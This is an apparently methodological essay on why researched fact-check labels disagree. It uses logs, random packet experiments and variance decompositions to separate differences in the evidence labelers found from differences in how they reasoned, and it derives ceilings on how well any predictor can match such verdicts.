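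Different addresses can also hold the same evidence. If a news agency reports correction B, dozens of websites may print the story. Suppose a project treats every distinct list of addresses as a separate evidence set, and no two labelers have the same list. Each set then belongs to only one labeler, so verdicts can't vary within it, and the formula attributes 100 percent of the disagreement to evidence instead of 48 percent.

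A simple way to find copies is to remove menus and advertisements, break each text into overlapping runs of five words, and divide the number of distinct runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two texts combined. A project could start by treating pairs above 0.8 as copies and having a person check those between 0.3 and 0.8, then adjust these cutoffs after looking at some real pairs.

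This won't catch an article that reports the correction in its own words, so someone should also mark each page for the facts that bear on the claim, such as whether it mentions the two losses. For the governor's claim, these marks matter more than the addresses. The person who adds them shouldn't see the verdicts, or she may be tempted to mark pages in a way that explains the verdicts.

### AI summaries

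Suppose a labeler asks a chatbot about the governor and reads that the state added jobs in all twelve months, with links to report A and a later news story. If she opens neither link, the summary is her only evidence. If the news story reports correction B, a log that listed both links as read would wrongly include the correction in her evidence.

The log should keep the labeler's question, the full answer, the addresses it links to, the name and version of the system, and the date. It should list the links she opened with the other pages she visited, and list the unopened links separately. The project should also save copies of the unopened sources to check whether the summary left something out. Asking the system again later can't replace these records, because the repeated runs by Pykälä and Kaski shared very few sources. Search engines also show summaries above their results even when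 no one asks for them, so the saved results page has to include them.

### Prior knowledge and the effect of being logged

The second labeler knew that departments revise job figures, which is probably why she thought of her third query. Software can't record this background knowledge. Soprano and colleagues had workers rate their confidence in their knowledge of the topic, but a rating doesn't show what a person knows. It's better to ask labelers, before they search, to write down what they remember about the topic, though they will still leave things out.

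Logging may also change how labelers do their research. Labelers who know somebody will read their search history may avoid websites that would embarrass them, or open extra pages to look thorough. Those who have to give a running verdict may become attached to an early answer, or think harder than they otherwise would. The crowd studies logged every worker, so they have no unlogged workers for comparison. Logging can also affect who takes part. The browser extension is probably why so many searchers dropped out of the fifth study by Aslett and colleagues.

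A project can test for these effects by randomly assigning some labelers to give only a verdict and a link. A small test won't be enough. Suppose 69 percent of the labelers who don't keep a log and 59 percent of those who do call the governor's claim true. With 100 labelers in each group, the 10-point difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error is about 3.4 points. Spreading the test over many claims would give the same precision without requiring hundreds of people to research the same claim.

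### Privacy and consent

Soprano and colleagues gave workers an information sheet that explained what data the researchers would collect and how they would use it. Participation was anonymous, and workers could have their data deleted by sending an email. A full browsing log needs stronger protection because a worker's queries can reveal her town, employer or illnesses even if her name is missing, particularly if the browser extension keeps running after she finishes the task.

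The safest arrangement is a separate browser profile that records only during the research. Labelers should be able to remove entries before they submit the log, but the log should show where entries were removed. Otherwise, if labelers delete visits to partisan websites, the project will underestimate how many relied on them. Experts whom labelers consult also need to consent, because the labelers' notes may contain remarks the experts would not make in public. The log can usually identify an expert by role instead of name.

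### What to drop first

A project that needs to record less can drop time on each page first, because a long visit may mean either careful reading or a page left open during lunch. It can drop highlighted passages next if most pages are short, since the saved copies show what the pages contain.

Asking labelers for running verdicts and written notes lengthens a short task proportionally more than a long one. In the work by Aly and colleagues, checking a claim took 165 seconds on average. Two minutes of forms would add more than 70 percent to that time, but less than 1 percent to the five hours Ought had in mind. When the research is short, a project could ask only a random fifth of labelers for running verdicts.

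The record for each labeler should include the pages opened, saved copies of them, any AI answers and notes on people consulted, because these make up the evidence set. The queries, the results shown and a one-click reason for stopping take little effort to record once logging software is in place. A project without such software can ask labelers to list every page they open, including those they reject, and to save copies of the pages that affected their verdict.

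If collecting even this from every labeler is too expensive, the project can collect full logs from a random sample. With 100 logs on the governor's claim, it could estimate, to within about 9 percentage points, the share of labelers who find correction B.

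## Finding out whether a disagreement came from evidence or from reasoning

Two labelers who disagree about the governor's claim may have read different documents, but they might have disagreed even if they had read the same ones. A source log shows which labelers had the same evidence. Measuring how much the evidence affected their judgments requires an experiment that randomly assigns documents to labelers.

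### What logs can show on their own

With logs, a project can sort pairs of labelers by whether they found the same evidence, then compare how often each kind of pair agrees. On the governor's claim, both labelers found the same evidence in 58 percent of pairs, either report A alone or report A and correction B. These pairs agree 80 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for pairs in which only one labeler found the correction.

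The 80 percent is slightly above the 78 percent calculated earlier for two labelers given the same evidence set at random, because labelers who have read only report A agree more often and are overrepresented among the matching pairs. They are 70 percent of labelers but account for 84 percent of those pairs.

The logs alone can't show how much of the gap between 80 and 26 percent the correction caused. They would contain the same figures in the earlier example, where skeptics were the ones who found the correction and the correction itself accounted for only about a quarter of the variance.

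An annotator's verdict can also influence which evidence they highlight. Aly and colleagues found that pairs of annotators who highlighted identical evidence agreed on the verdict much more often than other pairs. The evidence may have led them to the same verdict, but annotators who have decided that a claim is false will also tend to highlight the passages that refute it.

### The same verdict from different papers

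*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* shows that the connection between sources and verdicts can be loose. Wührl and colleagues took medical claims from tweets, such as "dantrolene treats malignant hyperthermia", and had two trained annotators check them against PubMed. Each claim came with a starting query made of its medical terms. The annotators read the titles and abstracts of the first five results, then changed the query if they needed to. If they still had no evidence after three minutes, they marked the claim unverifiable.

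In a test on ten claims, the two annotators agreed on every verdict, for a kappa of 1.0. But they often cited different papers, even though they had started from the same query. For the claims they both marked as supported, the number of papers both cited divided by the number either cited averaged only 0.29. The test was small, and neither annotator marked any claim as refuted, so the result may not apply to contested claims.

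The team also gave ten claims to nine computational linguistics students and to ten people with a background in medicine or biology, whom they recruited online. Agreement was much lower, with an average kappa of 0.24 between pairs of students and 0.22 between pairs of experts. The table shows the average overlap between the sources of two people who checked the same claim.

| Verdicts of the pair | Students | Experts |
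|---|---|---|
| Both supported | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Both refuted | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| One supported, one refuted | 0.38 | 0.20 |

People who reached opposite verdicts shared at least as many papers as pairs who both marked a claim as supported. If different sources were the main reason for opposite verdicts, they should have shared fewer than people who agreed. Pairs who both marked a claim as refuted shared the most, perhaps because researchers publish negative results less often, which leaves fewer papers to find. For experts, the figure for refuted claims is based on only about seven pairs.

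So knowing whether two people cited the same source isn't enough to tell whether they reached the same verdict. Wührl and colleagues suspect that interpreting a paper correctly may take biomedical knowledge. If so, some of the disagreement among the students would be reasoning noise.

However, the table can't show how much of the disagreement was reasoning noise. Some medical claims have only one or two relevant papers, and everyone who checks them will cite those papers whatever they conclude. With ten claims, one or two like this could produce the whole pattern. The overlap also includes only cited papers, and two people who cited the same paper may have read different ones before it.

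### When one labeler finds nothing

The table leaves out every pair in which somebody marked the claim unverifiable, because that person had no paper to compare. The overlap figures therefore omit the clearest cases of evidence-path noise, in which one person found evidence and the other found none.

In the main study, the trained annotators marked 30.9 percent of 1,448 claims as unverifiable. This share depended heavily on how long they searched. For 244 of the claims they did verify, they found evidence only after changing the starting query. If they had stopped at that query, they would have marked 48 percent of all the claims as unverifiable. A longer time limit would probably have lowered the share below 30.9 percent, because the annotators were pretty or very confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of the claims they could not verify.

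The students and the experts differed in the same way. Their majority verdicts matched on eight of the ten claims. On the other two, the experts found support and the students found nothing usable, so there was no claim that one majority called "supported" and the other called "refuted".

Even a verdict of "unverifiable" can come from reasoning rather than from missing evidence. One student may never see the paper that an expert cites, while another opens it and decides that it doesn't address the claim. Both record the same verdict, and you can tell the two cases apart only from a log of the pages each student opened.

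### Assigning evidence at random

An experiment can separate the effect of the documents from the habits and beliefs of the people who found them:

1. Labelers research the claim independently, and the project keeps their logs.
2. The project picks one log at random and puts everything that labeler found into a packet.
3. Two fresh labelers read the packet and give their verdicts separately. They come from the same pool as the searchers but have not researched this claim, and they may not search.
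4. The project repeats this with a newly drawn log for each pair, then compares how often these pairs agree with how often pairs of independent searchers agree.

Drawing logs at random gives each evidence set the right weight. For the governor's claim, about 70 of every 100 pairs would receive report A alone, and about 30 would also receive correction B. A project that gave everybody the same packet would find either 82 or 68 percent agreement, depending on which packet it chose.

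Suppose that 78 of 100 same-packet pairs agree about the governor, compared with 57 of 100 pairs who searched independently. Sharing evidence reduces disagreement from 43 to 22 percent, so the share of disagreement that comes from evidence is:

(0.78 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.21 / 0.43 = 49 percent

This matches the 48 percent from the variance formula apart from rounding. The two figures must match because the chance that two labelers disagree on a true-or-false verdict is twice the variance, and the factor of two cancels out. For ratings or probabilities, a project can replace the disagreement rate with the average squared difference between the two verdicts in a pair.

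The difference of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.065, the square root of (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 100. The difference is more than three standard errors from zero, so the experiment would show convincingly that evidence matters, but the estimate of how much it matters would be imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 49 percent runs from about 21 to 67 percent. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, it would run from about 41 to 55 percent.

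A project can narrow the interval without recruiting more searchers by comparing every independent searcher with every other one instead of forming separate pairs. With 200 searchers, this cuts the standard error of their disagreement rate from 0.050 to 0.025. The project can also spread the experiment over many claims, with two searchers and two packet readers for each, so that it doesn't need hundreds of people to research the same claim. The result is then an average over the claims, which is usually what a project needs.

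### What the experiment finds when labelers differ

This experiment can show whether skeptics are the ones who find the correction, which the logs alone can't. If they are, two people with the same packet agree only 68 percent of the time instead of 78, because each packet goes to a mix of skeptics and other people. Evidence then accounts for about a quarter of the disagreement, though the estimate from the logs would still be about half. The gap between the two estimates shows how much of the apparent effect of evidence came from the people who found it.

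A small experiment could miss this. If 68 of 100 same-packet pairs agreed, the difference from 57 would be only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Reading a packet also differs from searching because people may trust evidence more after spending an hour looking for it. The project can test for this without recruiting anyone else by comparing readers from different pairs, whose packets came from independently drawn logs. If these readers agree about 57 percent of the time, as the searchers do, reading packets produces about as much disagreement as searching. If they agree 65 percent of the time, the difference in documents accounts only for the gap between 65 and 78 percent. The gap between 57 and 65 percent comes from something else about searching alone, such as people with strong opinions finding pages that suit them.

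The packet should contain the saved pages, AI answers and notes of conversations, in the order the first labeler saw them. It should also list her failed searches, because a search that finds no correction is evidence too. It should leave out her highlights, running verdicts and final verdict. The packet can't include what she already knew, so the experiment counts the effect of remembered facts as reasoning.

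### Why showing a labeler a colleague's sources is a different test

Showing each of two disagreeing labelers the other's sources and asking them to judge again tests what happens when they pool their evidence, not when they swap it. If one has read only report A and the other has also read correction B, both will have read both documents after the exchange. In a swap, the second labeler would have to judge the claim from report A alone, which they can't do after reading the correction.

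Having pairs of searchers pool their sources can understate or exaggerate how much of their disagreement came from evidence. In the packet experiment, 30 percent of pairs read the correction. After pairs of searchers exchange sources, 51 percent have read it, because only one of the two needs to find it (1 − 0.7²). If they then judged the documents just as fresh readers would, they would agree 75 percent of the time, less often than pairs in the packet experiment, because the correction is harder to agree about than report A. Evidence would appear to account for (0.749 − 0.572) / 0.428, or 41 percent of disagreement instead of 48. If the extra document settled a claim for everyone, pooling would exaggerate the effect of evidence instead.

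The labelers have also committed to a verdict before the exchange. Some will defend it, and others will give way to a colleague. The shared-links condition that Resnick and colleagues tested avoids this problem because its workers had not searched first, but each worker saw links from several searchers, so the condition also pooled evidence.

Exchanging sources is a good way to find out whether labelers would agree if they knew what their colleagues knew, but it can't measure how much of their original disagreement came from differences in evidence.

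### Several packets and several labelers

The packet experiment produces one figure for reasoning noise. Generalizability theory can divide that figure further. Psychologists use it to find out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the test takers, the questions and the examiners. In a crossed design, where every labeler judges every packet, the analysis can separate differences between packets, differences between labelers, and differences in how particular labelers respond to particular packets.

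Suppose that the people who check the governor's claim are of three kinds. A fifth say "true" whether or not they have read the correction. A tenth say "false" either way, because they distrust initial figures. The other 70 percent say "true" after report A and "false" once they have read correction B. This gives the same verdicts as before, 90 percent "true" for report A alone and 20 percent for both documents. The variance splits as follows:

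| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | 0.103 | 48% |
| Labeler | 0.067 | 31% |
| Labeler's response to a particular packet | 0.044 | 21% |

The packet component is the evidence term from the variance formula, and the other two add up to the reasoning noise of 0.111. About 60 percent of that noise comes from labelers who lean the same way whatever they read. The last component is harder to interpret in real data because, if each labeler judges each packet only once, it also includes slips and changes of mood.

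The components show whether a project needs more labelers or more packets. If L labelers each judge the same P randomly drawn packets, the variance of their average verdict is:

0.103/P + 0.067/L + 0.044/(P × L)

With two packets and ten labelers, this is 0.060. Recruiting 90 more labelers lowers it only to 0.052, because all of them read the same two packets. Keeping the ten labelers but drawing ten packets instead of two lowers it to 0.017.

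A fully crossed design is difficult for one claim because labelers remember what they have read. For the governor's claim, the project could ask for a verdict after report A and again after adding correction B, though people may stick to their first answer. When packets don't build on each other like this, each labeler can judge many claims and see only one packet for each. The project can then still separate the effects of packets from those of labelers, but the labeler component covers only a general leaning across claims, such as a habit of saying "false". A labeler's distrust of one particular governor is counted in the last component.

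### How much people disagree about fixed evidence

Several studies gave everyone the same evidence, so most of the disagreement they found was noise in people's reasoning. None of them had a comparison group search for its own evidence on the same claims, so they can't show how much of all disagreement would come from this noise.

One of the largest is the first version of AmbiFC, a dataset that Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) described in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*. Crowdworkers turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into claims. Others then read a short section of a Wikipedia page and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They were told not to use other pages or outside knowledge. Five people judged each section that seemed to contain evidence.

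Their kappa was only 0.361. It was 0.522 for the introductions of Wikipedia pages, which contain more of the relevant facts, and lower for later sections. Most disagreements were about whether the text said enough to decide. People split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases and between "refuted" and "neutral" in 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" in only 6,248. Carelessness probably explains only a small part of this. The team reviewed more than 12,000 annotations by hand and found that about 3 percent broke the guidelines, even though it checked error-prone workers more often.

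Two people who stopped at different sections of the same page could also reach opposite verdicts and both be right about what they had read. After the team combined the workers' answers into one label per section, 15 percent of claims in the dataset had at least one section that supported them and another that refuted them. For instance, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true of the United Kingdom but false of the United States.

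The disagreement comes from the claim's failure to name a country, though it looks like evidence-path noise. Naming the country would remove the disagreement even if the labelers searched and reasoned as before. A project should therefore check whether labelers understood the question the same way before it estimates how much of their disagreement came from evidence and how much from reasoning.

Agreement was higher in a smaller study reported in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a paper on measuring the accuracy of text from language models. Three annotators judged 50 claims, all using the same list of up to ten Google results for each claim. All three agreed on 82 percent of the claims, and kappa was 0.73. Two annotators picked at random agreed about 87 percent of the time.

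Song and colleagues examined the nine claims that caused disagreement and identified four causes:

- An annotator made a mistake, such as misreading a name.
- Annotators interpreted the wording differently, for example where the claim had "can" and the evidence had "could".
- The claim was long and complicated.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and one annotator may have missed the connection.

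Better instructions might help with the wording, and shorter claims might help with the complexity, but neither would help much with indirect evidence, which is common in real research. For example, Correction B may list revised totals without mentioning the governor or her claim, so a labeler has to work out that two of the months now show losses.

Annotators in this study saw only titles and short extracts from the pages, so their packets might have contained too little evidence. To find out, the researchers read the full pages for 15 claims that had been judged inconclusive. This settled only one claim. Two others were too vague to check, and further Google searches for the remaining 12 found only one weak contradiction. At least in this sample, larger packets would have changed few verdicts.

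### Experts with the same data

Experts have this problem too. In many-analyst studies, researchers test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes these studies as a way to measure how much conclusions depend on reasonable choices of method. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. They gave the teams data from a large international survey and immigration figures for the countries it covered.

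Some teams gave separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions in all, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. Two conclusions picked at random would match only 45 percent of the time. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs about immigration did not explain the differences. The organizers also identified 107 common decisions in the teams' analyses, but these explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the numerical results. Even a detailed record of what people did may leave most of their disagreement unexplained.

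The 45 percent probably overstates the noise from reasoning alone. Breznau and colleagues allowed teams to add data from other sources, so the evidence was not completely fixed. Engzell (2023) argued in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the question wasn't fixed either, because the study tested several hypotheses. The data had six measures of support for social policy, on subjects from pensions to housing, and at least two measures of immigration. Immigration might reduce support for housing aid but leave support for pensions unchanged, in which case two teams could reach different conclusions and both be right.

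Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That justifies the design for learning how far published conclusions can vary. But Engzell's objection still holds if the figure is used to measure how differently people reason about one question, because it combines differences in analysis with differences in how teams interpreted the question.

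A newer study in *Nature*, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, used more specific questions and a more representative sample. Its organizers took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. These figures imply that two analysts of the same claim agreed at least about 61 percent of the time. As in the Wikipedia study, direct contradiction was much rarer than disagreement about whether the evidence was strong enough.

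### Separating mistakes from defensible differences

Reasoning noise includes both mistakes, such as misread tables, and reasonable differences of opinion. Researchers will want to remove the mistakes, but they should keep the differences of opinion if they are trying to predict what people actually conclude. Breznau and colleagues found both. A few teams' results changed after the organizers found coding errors or discovered that the models the teams had run didn't match the ones they had planned. But no team chose to change its analysis after seeing the others' findings, though all were free to.

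Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, developed a method for telling labeling errors from genuine disagreements. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if every annotator who had chosen it now rejected their own reason for it.

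By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or about 15 percent, counting each label once per sentence pair. Annotators still accepted 89 percent of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 83 percent. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the team kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 when it kept only those that the other annotators accepted. Part of the second increase is automatic, because removing the labels that other annotators reject leaves the ones they share.

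Real differences remained after annotators withdrew their own mistakes. The average sentence pair still had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8. The team had chosen sentence pairs that people disagreed about in an earlier study, so errors and real differences are probably both more common here than in ordinary data.

For one pair of sentences, whether a label counted as an error depended on who judged the reason for it. The first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gave 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round, the same annotator rejected this reason, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't set an upper limit. The method counts the label as an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted the reason,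 so a majority vote among them would have kept the label.

A project can add this second round to the packet experiment by asking labelers for a one-sentence reason with each verdict. Only labelers who had the same packet should judge one another's reasons. Otherwise, a labeler who has read only report A could see the reason "the department later corrected two months" and learn about correction B, which would make the round another way to pool evidence.

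Suppose that half the people who call the governor's claim true after reading both documents thought the correction covered a different year. When they see the other readers' reasons, they realize their mistake and change their verdict to "false". The share who say "true" after reading both documents falls from 20 to 10 percent, and reasoning noise falls from 0.111 to 0.090, so mistakes caused about a fifth of it. But the evidence term rises from 0.103 to 0.134, because the correction now changes more people's minds, and the total variance rises from 0.214 to 0.224. Training labelers to read corrections carefully would therefore make those who search alone disagree slightly more, because their verdicts would depend more on whether they had found the correction.

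## Calculating how well any predictor can agree with researched verdicts

The agreement ceiling is the highest percentage of recorded verdicts that any predictor could match. For the governor's claim, it is 87 percent if the predictor is given what each labeler found and 69 percent if it isn't, so even a perfect predictor would get many individual verdicts wrong. A project needs the ceiling to interpret its results. A model that matches 65 percent of verdicts could improve by at most 4 percentage points if the ceiling is 69 percent, but by up to 22 if it is 87 percent.

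### Ceilings for the governor's claim

A predictor that gets only the question can't distinguish between labelers, so it has to give the same answer for all of them. Since 69 percent of labelers say "true", it can match at most 69 percent of verdicts, by always answering "true".

Other scores reward other answers. If the predictor gives a probability c that the labeler will say "true", its expected squared error is:

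0.214 + (c − 0.69)²

The first term is the total variance of the verdicts, which the predictor can't change. The second term is zero when c is 0.69, so the lowest possible squared error is 0.214. Answering 1 would match the most verdicts but raise the squared error to 0.31.

Logarithmic loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the recorded verdict. Its average is also lowest, at 0.619, when the predictor answers 0.69. Absolute error, by contrast, averages 0.43 for a predictor that answers 0.69 and 0.31 for one that answers 1, so a project that scores probabilities by absolute error will train its model to overstate its certainty.

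Now suppose the predictor is also told which evidence set the labeler found. It can answer "true" when the labeler found only report A and "false" when the labeler found both documents, which matches 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87 percent of verdicts. If it instead gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 in those two cases, its squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111, which is the reasoning noise calculated earlier.

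The general formulas use Y for the verdict and X for everything the predictor knows:

- Highest match rate: E[max P(Y = y | X)], where the maximum is over the possible verdicts y
- Lowest squared error: E[Var(Y|X)]
- Lowest logarithmic loss: E[−ln P(Y|X)]

The next table applies them to four kinds of predictor. The second row uses the earlier example in which the governor's supporters find correction B 10 percent of the time and her opponents find it 50 percent of the time. The third row uses the earlier example in which 40 percent of labelers keep searching after report A and three-quarters of those find the correction.

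| What the predictor knows | Highest match rate | Lowest squared error | Lowest logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 69% | 0.214 | 0.619 |
| The question and the labeler's politics | 69% | 0.194 | 0.572 |
| The question and whether the labeler kept searching | 79% | 0.148 | 0.460 |
| The question and the labeler's evidence set | 87% | 0.111 | 0.378 |

The squared error falls by 0.103 between the first row and the last, which equals the evidence-path noise. A predictor can remove some of this error only if its inputs include the path or something correlated with it, such as the labeler's politics or her decision to keep searching.

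Knowing a labeler's politics lowers the squared error but leaves the match rate at 69 percent, because most supporters and opponents alike say "true". Researchers who counted only matches would conclude that politics had no effect on the verdicts.

A predictor that also knows the labelers can exceed 87 percent. In the earlier example with three kinds of people, a fifth always say "true", a tenth always say "false" and the rest follow the evidence. A predictor that knew both the evidence set and the kind of labeler would match every verdict. A ceiling therefore depends on the score used and the information the predictor has, and a project that reports a ceiling should state both.

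For these three scores, the ceiling for a set of claims is the average of the ceilings for the individual claims. This isn't true of some other scores, such as F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases it finds). A predictor that knows only the question can reach an F1 of 0.82 on the governor's claim if "true" counts as the positive answer, but only 0.47 if "false" does. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) introduces a way to find the best believable result on any score by simulation, including scores for ranked lists. A simple version for the governor's claim would draw thousands of sets of verdicts from the known shares and score the best available answers against each set.

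### Ratings by four journalists

Predictions of ratings are often scored by their correlation with the actual ratings, and the correlations between raters give an estimate of the highest score a predictor can reach. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, the four journalists researched the same 368 articles separately, and the average correlation between two journalists' ratings was 0.65.

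Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth about the article, an offset that the whole group of raters shares, and the individual rater's noise. The truth and the offset together make up the journalists' consensus, and a predictor that knows only the article can do no better than to predict it. Let S be the variance of the consensus across articles and N the variance of each journalist's noise. If the journalists are interchangeable, with independent noise of the same size, the correlation between two of them is:

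r = S / (S + N)

The correlation between the consensus and one journalist's ratings is S / √(S(S + N)), which simplifies to √r. When r is 0.65, the ceiling is about 0.81. Its square is 0.65, so 35 percent of the variance in a journalist's ratings can't be predicted from the article alone.

This assumes that the journalists are interchangeable, which their own data can test. If they are, the average rating of k journalists should have a correlation with another journalist of:

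r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Journalists in the panel | Predicted correlation | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 (used to fit the formula) | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.81 | None |

The predictions are slightly too high. Part of the gap could come from rounding. One journalist gave no rating for 56 of the articles, mostly for lack of information, so some panels were smaller than their nominal size. Accounting for this would lower the predictions by less than 0.01 if those articles were typical. Journalists may also have used the scale differently, and someone who often gives a 1 or a 7 has more influence on a panel's average.

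The three reported correlations also allow a second estimate of the ceiling. Under the same model, 1 divided by the squared correlation is a linear function of 1/k. Fitting a line to the three values and extending it to an unlimited panel gives a ceiling of 0.78. A ceiling of roughly 0.8 is therefore reasonable, but the second decimal place isn't reliable with only four journalists.

The formula is more accurate for lay raters who searched alone. Pairs of them had an average correlation of 0.47, which implies a correlation of 0.94 between the averages of two groups of 18, the same figure Resnick and colleagues report. An average of 18 lay raters therefore contains little noise, yet its correlation with a journalist was only 0.74. Removing the remaining noise would raise it to about 0.76. A model trained to reproduce the lay consensus perfectly would also reach only about 0.76, because the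 lay consensus differs slightly from the journalists' consensus.

An average ceiling can also hide differences between the people whose verdicts a model predicts. If three journalists each had a correlation of 0.85 with the consensus and the fourth had 0.68, the correlations between pairs of journalists would still average 0.65 and the average ceiling would be 0.81. But no predictor given only the article could correlate above 0.68 with the fourth journalist's ratings.

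Because the journalists searched separately, the unpredictable 35 percent reflects differences in both the evidence they found and how they reasoned about it, in unknown proportions. If half of it came from the evidence, a predictor that also knew what each journalist had found could reach a correlation of √0.825, or about 0.91.

Researchers who don't trust their estimate of the ceiling can compare a model with people instead. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches its performance. A model with a correlation of 0.73 has a rater equivalence of three journalists. Such a model may be good enough for practical use, even though it would still be some way below the ceiling.

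### What the 2018 error table can and can't show

Evans and colleagues tried to predict the slow judgments that ThinkAgain's volunteers made about political claims. The table gives the squared error of each method when the training data included all the available slow judgments.

| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Predict the average answer to true claims or to false claims, given the truth | 0.112 |
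| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.123 |
| Singular value decomposition, which looks for patterns across users and claims | 0.124 |
| Nearest neighbors, which relies on similar users | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.130 |
| Neural network with answers that change steadily over time | 0.131 |
| Always predict 50 percent | 0.137 |
| Predict that everyone gives the right answer with full confidence | 0.242 |

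The best trained model had an error of 0.123, only 0.014 lower than always predicting 50 percent. Training on more slow judgments would probably not have helped much, since removing about 97 percent of them raised the lowest error only to 0.127.

A predictor could get below 0.112, because the method that produced that figure used only whether each claim was true. It predicted the same probability for every true claim, whether the claim was easy or hard to check. A predictor that also took into account that nearly everyone gets a particular claim right could give a more accurate probability for that claim.

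The claim also determines the truth, so an ideal predictor given only the claim could in principle work it out. The lowest possible error for such a predictor is therefore at most 0.112, apart from sampling error. If it is 0.11, the best model has already made about half of the possible improvement over always predicting 50 percent, but if it is 0.05, the model has made about a sixth.

The figure of 0.123 is not a ceiling either, because it is only one model's result. That model also had more information than the claim itself. Evans and colleagues drew the test judgments at random from the whole dataset, so the training data could include other people's answers to the same claim. In about a fifth of cases, the training data also included the same person's fast answer.

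The 0.242 in the last row is informative for another reason. A method that always predicts the right answer has an error equal to the average squared distance between the volunteers' answers and the truth. The 0.242 is therefore the volunteers' own squared error, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. Combining it with the 0.137 for always predicting 50 percent shows how much probability they gave to the right answer on average:

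0.5 + (0.25 + 0.137 − 0.242) = 0.645

Predicting the truth was thus a poor way to predict these people, even worse than predicting 50 percent.

### Finding the missing ceiling

Finding the lowest possible error for a predictor given only the claim requires slow judgments of the same claim by at least two people. Half the squared difference between two judgments is an unbiased estimate of the variance for that claim. If one person answers 80 percent and another 40 percent, the estimate is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08. An estimate from one pair is imprecise, but averaging over hundreds of claims gives a usable lower bound on the error for the whole set.

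The 2018 data should contain some of these pairs, since each political claim had an average of between 1.5 and slightly more than two judges. The lower average is 2,658 slow judgments divided by 1,769 claims, so at most 889 claims could have two or more slow judgments.

Ought's public repository keeps the responses to political claims in a folder named "politifact", so they can be counted exactly. An analyst would keep one slow judgment per person per claim, drop the claims that only one person judged, and average the variance estimates for the rest. If 889 claims had two judgments each and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.13, the average would have a standard error of about 0.004. That would be precise enough to tell a floor of 0.05 from one of 0.11, if the claims with two judgments are typical of the others.

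To calculate the highest possible agreement for a predictor that is told who is answering, the same person must judge the same claim more than once; comparing different people's judgments isn't enough. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that repeat labels help separate the sources of variation, and found in a systematic review that language researchers very rarely report them.

### Why a model can beat the agreement between two people

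A model can match researched verdicts more often than two people agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the ceiling that many researchers have taken it to be. For the governor's claim, two labelers who search separately agree 57 percent of the time, while a model that always answers "true" matches 69 percent of verdicts.

With two possible verdicts, let p be the share of labelers who say "true". Two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A model that always gives the more common verdict therefore agrees with a labeler at least as often as another labeler does. Using one labeler's verdict to predict another's gives a squared error of 0.43, twice the floor of 0.214.

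Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same thing by simulation. Two simulated annotators labeled items as positive with a probability that depended on one number, x. Each annotator labeled half of the 1,000 training items and all 100 test items, and a logistic regression learned from the combined training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

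The two annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person who labels the whole test set twice. A predictor can therefore also agree with a person's labels more closely than she agrees with herself.

The team then made the simulation more realistic by varying how consistent the annotators were, how far their thresholds differed and how consistent the model was. In some versions, the annotators also used a second number that the model never received. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its advantage grew when the annotators' thresholds were further apart, because it learned a compromise between them. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that had exceeded human agreement.

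All eight cases in which the model lost involved the second number. Something similar happens when labelers can look up facts that a model can't. Suppose that in a set of claims like the governor's, the official report instead contradicts half of the claims, and 69 percent of labelers call those "false". Two labelers still agree 57 percent of the time, because they usually read the same report. A model without access to the reports can only guess, so it agrees with a labeler 50 percent of the time.

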